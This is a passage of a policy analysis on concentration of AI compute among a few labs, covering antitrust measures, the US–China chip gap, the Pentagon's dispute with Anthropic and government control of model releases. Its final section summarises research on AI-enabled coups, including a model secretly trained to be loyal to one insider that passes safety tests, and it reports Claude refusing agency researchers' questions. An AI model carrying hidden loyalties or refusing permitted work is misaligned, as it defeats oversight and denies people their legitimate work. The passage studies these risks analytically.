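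FTC Chairman Ferguson thinks competition among language model developers is "pretty ferocious". He points to new models arriving almost every week and the falling cost of building a competitive one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He worries more about companies that sell chips, power and construction, because a monopolist among them could squeeze every lab. When an interviewer asked whether four or five large labs were enough, he declined to name a number.

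Customers seem to keep much of the value AI produces. Patel argues that users gain more from the models than the labs do. His examples are Meta, which uses them to improve its advertising systems, and the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast where he made the argument. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured the gains. The labs' margins have also grown quickly over the past year and a half.

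A wide margin does not prove that a lab faces too little competition, however, because companies in any industry with large fixed costs have to charge well above the cost of serving one more customer. Anthropic brings in $6.70 or more for every dollar it spends on compute to serve customers, but about $1.80 per dollar of compute once research is included.

Having only a few firms may also make sense when fixed costs are large. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for research and training in those six months. If ten labs divided its customers equally, each would have to spend that much itself or do much less research. Corrigan accepts part of this argument. He cites economic research in which competition increases innovation up to a point, then reduces it because companies with thin profits cannot afford risky projects. Nobody knows where that point is for AI.

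Open-weight models also limit what the labs can charge. A company that rents chips to run one has no training costs to recover, so it can make a profit while charging only a little more than it pays for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore charge much more only for tasks their models do noticeably better.

This limit depends on someone else continuing to pay for training and publish the result. It also weakens when rents rise, because companies that host open models have thin margins. CNAS is very uncertain how much of the market "good enough" AI will win.

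### Measuring concentration

Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, and they look more closely at mergers there.

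At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10.9% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, Google DeepMind 9.9%, Anthropic 7.4%, Meta's lab 6.3% and SpaceXAI 3.9%. The squares of these shares add up to about 325. This is a minimum, because it leaves out all other users.

In the first scenario for the American share, OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. In 2028, OpenAI would then use 25.8% of the world's compute and Anthropic 17.6%. If the other three labs keep their 2025 shares, the index would rise to about 1,130. The table also gives results for the United States, assuming the other three labs have the same shares there as worldwide, and for a market of only the five labs.

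| Market | HHI, end of 2025 | HHI, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All users of AI compute, worldwide | 325 | 1,130 |
| All users of AI compute, United States | 375 | 1,400 |
| The five frontier labs only, worldwide | 2,200 | 2,800 |

With the same distribution of chips, the market can be very unconcentrated or highly concentrated, depending on who counts as part of it. The index remains below 1,800 even with the 2028 figures if the market includes every user of AI chips, but it was already above that threshold in 2025 if the market includes only frontier labs. Two labs with 30% of the total each would reach 1,800 by themselves (30² + 30²). In the third scenario, where OpenAI and Anthropic together use 70% of American compute, their shares alone would give an index of more than 2,500.

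A market should include whatever a buyer could reasonably use instead. A company that needs help with its hardest programming problems may have only three or four labs to choose from, while one that summarises emails can also use dozens of open-weight models. Akimitsu finds an index of about 1,150 for OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. In July 2026 no company had a fifth of the activity there, and Chinese developers together had about two-thirds. But OpenRouter makes switching easy and probably attracts customers who care about price, and its data excludes purchases made directly from a lab.

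People often apply a market share figure to a different market without noticing. In December 2025 Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said that three companies controlled two-thirds of American cloud computing capacity. The summary above Broadband Breakfast's article, *Brookings Panelists* (2025), gave the figure as two-thirds of AI compute instead.

Market power depends on what the labs sell, and even a well-chosen index would only measure their share of compute, which they buy. Anthropic started 2026 with about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. Even if its sales stayed at their July rate, it would take in about $49 billion in 2026, compared with the $36 billion OpenAI expects. Judging by a claim OpenAI made earlier in the year, different accounting rules may explain the whole gap. The two labs would then still have similar revenue despite very different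 amounts of compute.

Controlling a large share of an input can harm competition if it leaves too little for others. But in the first 2028 scenario, the compute available to everyone except OpenAI and Anthropic grows from 13 million to about 245 million H100e, almost nineteenfold. If the world's total grows by a factor of only 2.6 a year and the two labs still quadruple theirs, the compute left for others grows about sevenfold. Competitors would have far more compute than they have now, so the labs' growing share would shut them out only if the compute needed to compete grew even faster.

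### Whether more compute gives a lasting lead

The Chinese labs' progress suggests that a lab can stay near the front with much less compute than the leaders have. According to Patel, most leading Chinese labs have only 100 to 200 megawatts each, though ByteDance has much more. Anthropic should have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, or 25 to 50 times as much. Yet Patel thinks the Chinese labs' models are not far behind, at least as far as the public can tell. The true gap may be larger, because American labs have withheld some of their best models.

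Training a leading model also takes only a small part of a lab's chips. Patel says Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train Mythos. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The later training drew even less power at any one time. Anthropic had gigawatts by then, but coordinating a single training run across several sites is hard.

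Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, more than additional compute, have driven most of the recent progress in AI models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

A run of that size does not require many chips. If a gigawatt supplies a million H100e, and the chips reach 30% of their peak speed, a 200-megawatt site could finish 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. A Chinese lab with 100 megawatts of chips that do 40% as much work per watt could finish the same run in about seven weeks. Mythos may well have needed more computing power than most Claude models, but the final training run does not seem to be what keeps smaller labs from competing.

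Patel estimates that labs use about 50% of their compute for research into what to train, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for serving customers. At that split, a lab with 5 gigawatts would have 2.5 gigawatts for experiments, while one with 150 megawatts would have 75 megawatts, or 3% as much. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms can therefore account for most of the progress even though compute determines which labs discover them.

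How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly the discoveries spread. A competitor that learns which method worked can skip the hundreds of experiments that failed. It can find out by reading published research, hiring people from the leading lab or studying that lab's released models. Semafor cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their work, so the labs evidently consider copying a serious problem. If Chinese labs are close behind partly because they copy, their success does not show that they could lead with so few chips.

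Copying would become harder if the leading labs kept their best models to themselves. Patel suggests that a lab might use a model internally for six months before selling it. If AI takes over more of the research, the lab could make several rounds of improvements in that time that competitors never see. He also expects training to use more of the labs' compute, particularly if models learn continuously from the work they do. Either change would make a lead in compute last longer than it has so far.

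So far, compute alone has not been enough for a lab to succeed, and ideas, staff and customers evidently matter too. Meta's lab and SpaceXAI each had hundreds of thousands of H100e or more at the end of 2025, but SpaceX ended up renting one of its largest sites to Anthropic because Grok had far fewer users than Claude. People still did most of the research during this period, so it may be a poor guide to 2028.

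A lead in compute matters most clearly in serving customers. If a lab with 150 megawatts uses 40% of them to answer requests, it has 60 megawatts for customers. Even at $50 million per megawatt, it could sell only about $3 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's $65 billion. It could therefore take very few customers from Anthropic, even if its model were equally good.

Open-weight models offer a way around this, because the lab that trains a model doesn't have to own or rent the chips that run it. Once a Chinese lab with 150 megawatts publishes a model, any company with chips can run it for paying customers. Other companies could have about 245 million H100e in 2028, and they could use some of them to run open models whenever the leading labs charged too much. The leaders' advantage in serving customers therefore depends on their models being better than the best open one.

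### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to make the cloud companies sell their stakes in the labs. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that these stakes tie the labs to the companies they might otherwise displace, and notes that Anthropic's rising value added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in one quarter. But Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights, and selling them would not free any chips for smaller developers. A ban on such investments would also have made it much harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to grow into competitors of the large technology companies.

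CNAS wants the government to publish guidance that defines acceptable levels of concentration and explains when AI companies may cooperate on safety. Guidance on cooperation would settle much of the argument about Amodei's waiver. Defining acceptable concentration is harder because the concentration index for the same chips can be 325 or 2,200. A limit on compute could also punish a lab that grew because customers prefer its models. CNAS doubts that rigid rules would work in an industry that changes so quickly.

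Corrigan's first goal is more competition among the companies that supply compute. Newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda have grown quickly, but all three rent compute to Anthropic. In a shortage, new suppliers have the same reason as old ones to choose the customer who pays most. More suppliers would lower prices for everyone only if they added chips that nobody else would have installed.

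Governments could instead require cloud companies to treat customers equally. At the event where Wheeler spoke, Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called for extending principles from telephone regulation, such as open access, to AI. Such a requirement might stop a cloud company from favouring a lab it has invested in. It would help the startups in the FTC study less, because their problem was that they could not sign long contracts. Smaller cloud companies need such contracts to borrow money for new data centres, so requiring them to hold chips for occasional users could lead them to build fewer.

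Support for open-weight models would deal more directly with the labs' power over prices. CNAS recommends that the government help American developers produce safe ones. But a developer that gives a model away pays to train it, while other companies earn money from running it. CNAS also suggests limiting Chinese firms' access to the American market where security risks justify it. If those limits covered Chinese open-weight models, they would remove some of the strongest competition OpenAI and Anthropic face.

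Finally, governments could buy compute for universities and other public-interest researchers. Marciniak, writing about the European Union, argues that researchers need enough public capacity to test companies' claims and develop alternatives without depending on the companies they study. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt public data centre would cost about $4.4 billion. It would have as much power as some of China's leading labs, but only 2% of what Anthropic should have at the end of 2026. The data centre would be large enough for independent testing and for training fairly large models, but not for serving many customers. Because chips are in limited supply, the purchase could also raise prices for the small companies that already struggle to get them.

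## What it means for national security

Restraining OpenAI and Anthropic might help their American competitors, but it could also help Chinese labs. Large technology companies make this argument when they lobby against antitrust enforcement, and Corrigan accepts that they have a point. China's government closely supports its AI companies, and very large American firms can compete with them abroad better than small ones can. But he also thinks that relying on a few such firms makes the country more fragile. If two labs used half of American AI compute, both concerns would grow. The government would also have more power over AI, because it would have fewer companies to deal with.

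### The case for large American labs

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could build a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. American and allied companies make the best chips, and export controls keep most of those chips out of China. Anthropic expects this advantage to produce better models. It says Chinese labs have stayed close because they have talented researchers, smuggle chips, rent chips abroad and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic wants Washington to stop the smuggling, the renting and the distillation.

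Anthropic's most concrete example of the benefit is in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

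Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. Tighter export controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. In its favourable scenario, the few labs that lead the world are all American, but Anthropic doesn't argue that their lead depends on there being so few of them.

### The compute gap with China

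Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Epoch AI finds that their share has fallen, so they must have been buying less than 5% of new chips. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher figure, based on customs records and Chinese production. Since 2022, about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Customs records can also reveal some of the smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

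ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total compute, both about 2.8 million H100e. One researcher counted chips from every source, and another worked backwards from what Chinese models need. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a higher total for a later date, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

| What the estimate counts | Date | Million H100e | Estimate by |
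|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | Just over 1 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 0.66 (0.29 to 1.6) | Epoch AI |
| Chips in China and chips rented abroad | 2026 | 2.8 | ChinaTalk |
| Chips in China and chips rented abroad | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 | Institute for Progress |
| Chips in China and chips rented abroad | 2027 (forecast) | 8.8 | Institute for Progress |

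If the United States had three-quarters of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, it had about 15 million. That is almost fifteen times what Chinese companies officially owned, but only about five times ChinaTalk's total. Rented chips make up nearly a third of the 2027 forecast. American law restricts the sale of chips to China but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict remote access too, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

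Individual sites differ even more. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In November Epoch AI put this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The figure is closer to 5% if Colossus 2 now has almost 1.5 million H100e. A larger site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100e and should reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

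China has enough electricity for much larger sites but too few good chips, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. Horinger draws 170 megawatts and gets about 0.48 million H100e per gigawatt, roughly 40% of what Colossus 2 gets. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

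By allowing chip exports, the United States could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can. Since January, Washington has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a sale of that size would more than double ChinaTalk's total.

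### Whether a national lead needs a few very large labs

The five big American labs have so many chips that twice as many labs could share them equally and each would still have more than a leading Chinese company. If China's six leading AI companies split the country's 2.8 million H100e equally, each would have about 0.47 million. That is less than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American labs, was using at the end of 2025. The five together were using 6.1 million H100e, enough to give ten labs 0.61 million each.

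Concentration would matter more if China put all its chips into one project. Such a project would have had 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that Chinese companies compete vigorously, which makes pooling difficult. Many of the chips are also rented in other countries. OpenAI may soon have more compute than even a pooled Chinese project. If its compute triples or quadruples in 2026, it will end the year with 5 to 7 million H100e, compared with the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimates for all of China.

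The institute's work also gives a rough idea of how much a large lab adds to the American lead. It puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, which by itself would mean a lead of about 13 months. Distillation reduces that to about 6.5 months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if they contribute equally, each adds a little over three months without distillation and about half that with it. Splitting the leading lab into two equal labs would remove one doubling and so shorten the American lead by between one and a half and three months.

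The two new labs might recover some of that time by trying different methods. To show the danger of relying on a single approach, Corrigan cites DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with fewer chips that surprised the big American developers with a cheaper method. He compares those developers to the American carmakers that lost market share to small Japanese cars in the 1970s.

Even without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American AI industry should have far more compute than China by 2028. In the scenario where the two labs use 49% of American compute, everyone else in the country has about 165 million H100e. China will have about 18 million if its total reaches 8.8 million in 2027 and doubles in 2028. If the world's compute grows only 2.6-fold a year while the two labs still quadruple theirs, other American users would have about 50 million, roughly three times the Chinese total.

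However, the total AI computing power in the United States depends partly on OpenAI and Anthropic, because their leases help to finance many new data centres. If the two labs stopped growing, Google and Microsoft would take over some of their planned capacity, but the country would probably build less. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as the two labs do, so they can't support building on the same scale.

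It is also unclear how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down for safety's sake. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view, making the leading lab bigger looks useful even when the country is already well ahead.

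Chinese models are months behind American ones by most measures. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the American government's AI testers found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and that in July they judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. The gap is much smaller than the difference in chips would suggest, so protecting models from copying may do more for the American lead than making the largest labs larger.

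### What could go wrong with two suppliers

Concentrated markets carry security risks. Corrigan cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a fault at one cybersecurity company disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has caused an outage on that scale, but hospitals and agencies that build their systems on the same model could all lose service at once.

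A fire or an attack at one large site could badly hurt a lab. At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle data centre held about 40% of Anthropic's compute, but only about 4% of the operating AI compute in the United States. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but the labs are also adding more sites. If New Carlisle reaches 1.7 million H100e in 2028 and Anthropic has the 31 million implied by its projected capacity, the site will hold only about 5% of the lab's compute. OpenAI would depend more on its largest site, the New Mexico campus, which would provide about 14% of its planned total. Losing either site would be expensive, but the country would still have nearly all of its AI compute.

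A chip shortage could hit every lab at once. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced processors in Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips, so a war or blockade around Taiwan would stop most new supplies. Breaking up the labs would not reduce this risk, because their successors would need chips from the same factories. Anthropic has some protection against a fault in one design because it uses three kinds of chip, while OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in the semiconductor supply.

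Theft is harder to judge, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Labs have publicly complained about distillation. Anthropic says Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. Stealing the parameters would give a thief the whole model without having to do the years of research behind it. The government might find it easier to help two labs guard their models than ten. But Anthropic runs its models in the data centres of many suppliers, so even one lab has many places to protect.

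A large American lead in chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. If China stole a leading American model, it would struggle to offer it to hundreds of millions of users because it has too few chips. A military hacking unit needs far fewer chips, so the lead would probably protect American companies' sales better than it would protect American networks.

If one of the two labs went bankrupt, its data centres would stay in the country, and other companies could rent the chips. The government could block a foreign buyer on security grounds. Agencies that used the lab's models would still have to find a replacement or pay to keep the service running. If the other lab or a large technology company bought the failed one, the government would also have one fewer supplier. Corrigan says that after mergers left the Pentagon with a few large weapons contractors, it found it harder to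 negotiate good terms, and the contractors fell behind commercial companies in many areas of technology.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon lost access to models from Anthropic, a leading lab, in 2026 because they disagreed over how the military could use them. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

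After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

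On 3 March the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the exclusions in two different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one of the exclusions unlawful. She wrote that the government may not use national security as an excuse to punish its critics, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A week later a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

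On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as covering sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The government gave the court evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought it did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under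 FASCSA* (2026).

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude once it was installed. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Because every AI supplier trains its own models, the same reasoning could apply to any lab that disagrees with the Pentagon about how its models are used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

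Losing the $200 million contract did Anthropic little financial harm, since it was worth only about 1% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. Hegseth's original order to contractors was much more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon, and following the order literally would have meant they had to stop renting chips to Anthropic. The appeals court upheld a narrower exclusion, which restricts contractors' use of Claude only in their work for the Pentagon.

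The Pentagon could withstand the dispute because it had another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. If OpenAI had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, turn to Google or a smaller lab, or do without. The fewer leading labs there are, the more each can demand from the military, and the more tempted the government may be to force them to comply.

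### How the government used its power over new models

The government also showed in 2026 that it could control which AI models the public may use. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary system under which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order ruled out any mandatory licence. OpenAI agreed to take part within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare.

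Ten days later a Commerce Department letter used export controls to require a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so it had to shut both models down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains in its summary of an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

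| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order on voluntary testing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both go offline |
| 26 June | The department lets selected partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with more safeguards |
| 8 July | The administration reportedly approves a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
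| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the testing framework but keeps it secret |

Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other models already had the same abilities, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. At the time, the Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release, while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk.

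The legal basis for the shutdown is doubtful. Export rules can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who uses Claude over the internet receives its answers, not the model. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. Labs still have strong reasons to cooperate, because a court case can take months and a new model may be out of date by the time a judge rules.

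Critics from different political camps call the result a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours rapid technological progress, describes it as involuntary approval before release in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reaches the same conclusion in Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that the government acted without published rules or a clear mandate from Congress. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear by October which models the framework covered and whether labs could share them with foreign governments.

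The government needed only one letter and one request to restrict the newest models of two of the world's leading developers, partly because there were so few labs. With twenty labs at the frontier, officials would have had to negotiate with many more companies, and some would probably have refused. Open-weight models are even harder to control because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

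Using state power over a few labs could make the country safer if a model is dangerous, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to avoid American AI. At a meeting of G7 leaders in June, President Macron of France warned that American companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative. Heavy use of this power could therefore weaken the global lead that Anthropic wants the government to promote.

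Taking over a lab's compute would go much further than restricting its models. If OpenAI and Anthropic used half of American AI compute in 2028, the government could redirect that half by giving orders to two companies. In a war, it might use the chips to find flaws in enemy software or protect American networks. It could do something similar today through the five hyperscalers that own most of the chips, but it would have to decide which customers to cut off. The government did not take over any lab's compute in 2026.

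Conner also fears that an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, block one company's release while approving a competitor's, or secretly demand changes to what a model says. He presents no evidence that the government has done any of these things, but outsiders would find it hard to tell while the framework remains secret.

Publishing the rules would reduce this risk without ending the reviews. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle and suggests copying older export rules for encryption and computer hardware. Those rules gave companies public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its testing methods classified. An AI developer could learn in advance which capabilities trigger a review and how long it may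 last. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

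## What it means for power over government and society

The American government could overrule the labs in 2026, but it may not always be able to. Governments, armies and companies depend on large numbers of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the press. If AI systems come to do much of the world's work, whoever runs most of the compute will direct most of that labour and will need far less cooperation from everyone else.

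### How many workers a lab could run

In the August podcast with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel estimated how fast a lab's AI workforce could grow. An AI worker means enough running copies of a model to do one full-time employee's work. He says the leading labs' computing power grows four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds. Together these give growth of 12 to 15 times a year, which he rounds down to ten. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 10 million AI workers in 2026 to 100 million in 2027, a billion in 2028 and, if the growth continued, 10 billion in 2029, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

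Earlier in the conversation he used a different figure, which leads to a smaller workforce. He supposed that if models could do whole jobs, a gigawatt might support about a million white-collar workers. The table applies this figure to OpenAI's known plans. It assumes that workers per gigawatt rise about fourfold a year, because models need less compute (a factor of 3) and chips improve (a factor of 1.34).

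| End of year | OpenAI's capacity (GW) | Workers per GW (million) | Workers (million) | Dwarkesh Patel's figure (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2027 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 100 |
| 2028 | 16 | 16 | 260 | 1,000 |

OpenAI would reach a billion workers in 2028 only if it had the 62 GW that Dylan Patel's trend implies and models kept getting more efficient. Without further efficiency gains, 62 GW would run only about 110 million workers. The threefold efficiency gain is therefore the most important assumption, but Dwarkesh Patel doesn't say whether it applies to the compute needed to train a model or to run one. Reducing training compute does not by itself let a chip run more workers. Labs may also use the gain to build smarter models that need more compute per task. The table also overstates the number of workers because it leaves no chips for training.

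Current models cannot yet do most jobs unaided. Dwarkesh Patel said in August that they were far from completely replacing a white-collar employee. Revenue provides a rough check on his starting figure of 10 million workers. At $100,000 each, their work would be worth $1 trillion a year, about 28 times the revenue OpenAI expects in 2026. Customers gain more than they pay, and OpenAI uses about half of its compute itself, but these two factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

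The labs' share of AI labour is easier to estimate than the number of AI workers. If OpenAI and Anthropic use half of American AI compute, they can run about half of the country's AI workers, or more if their models are better. The power this gives them depends on how much of the country's work AI does.

### Whose work the AI does

A lab that runs half of the AI workers does not necessarily direct them, because customers decide what the workers they pay for do. Anthropic's prospectus gives the best evidence on how a lab divides its compute, and Tom's Hardware used it to estimate the following split.

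| Use of Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers (at most) | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 51% | 66% |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic spent much more on compute overall, but a smaller share went to serving customers. Spending on customers more than doubled, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Anthropic was using at least two-thirds of its compute itself while turning away paying work. The company does not disclose how much of that went to training and how much to copies of Claude working for its own staff.

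Dylan Patel expects the share of compute that serves customers to keep falling. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI. Anthropic has room to make this shift because each dollar it spends on serving customers brings in almost seven. It could cut customers' share of compute from 27% to about 18% and still cover its whole compute bill, its payments to sales partners and its marketing costs. Salaries and other expenses would raise the 18% minimum somewhat.

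Such a shift would matter because customers want many different things, while AI workers inside a lab all serve one employer. In the scenario where the two labs use 49% of American AI compute, Anthropic's split would mean at least 32% of the country's total is used for the labs' own purposes. Outsiders would also know less about what AI can do, since they can't test models that a lab keeps to itself.

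Government delays could make this worse. Dwarkesh Patel imagines officials in 2030 making a lab wait six months before it releases a model. If AI were then doing the research at three to six times today's speed, the lab could make as much progress during the wait as would take one and a half to three years at today's pace, while the public used the old model. He would prefer limits on internal use as well. Dylan Patel expects governments to impose them, and says that Anthropic already had to temporarily stop giving its foreign employees access to Mythos.

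### How a small group could take power

People who plan a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need and let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three routes:

- A political or military leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
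- Someone inside a lab trains a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model passes its safety tests, the army or the government installs it, and it later acts for that person.
- A few people get sole access to AI that is far better than anything others have at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Concentrated compute makes sole access more likely, because fewer labs could build a model of similar strength to defend against the first lab's model. It also makes a hidden loyalty more damaging, since each model would do more of the country's work. A leader who wanted obedient AI would have fewer companies to win over or threaten. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that labs test for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, which is hard when there are only two.

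A company could also gain lasting power slowly and legally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company with a temporary lead might buy up power sites or chip materials before others understood their value. OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve capacity years ahead, though they need it for their ordinary business and other companies own most of the sites.

Marciniak describes a milder form of power that he calls private governance, in which a company effectively makes rules for society by deciding who may use an essential service and on what terms. He thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when the service is important, its provider is hard to replace, and the provider's decisions are opaque and can't be effectively reviewed. Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can still switch to another model, so the labs don't fully meet his conditions. But a customer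 that had replaced most of its staff with one lab's AI would find switching much harder.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the advantages of AI leaders compound until competition disappears and that the resulting concentration will be almost impossible to reverse. The Chinese labs are a counterexample so far, since they remain only months behind with a small fraction of Anthropic's compute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain this by arguing that the people who would normally refuse to take part are no longer needed. Their explanation assumes that AI can reliably replace soldiers and officials, which today's models cannot do.

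### One flaw in every copy

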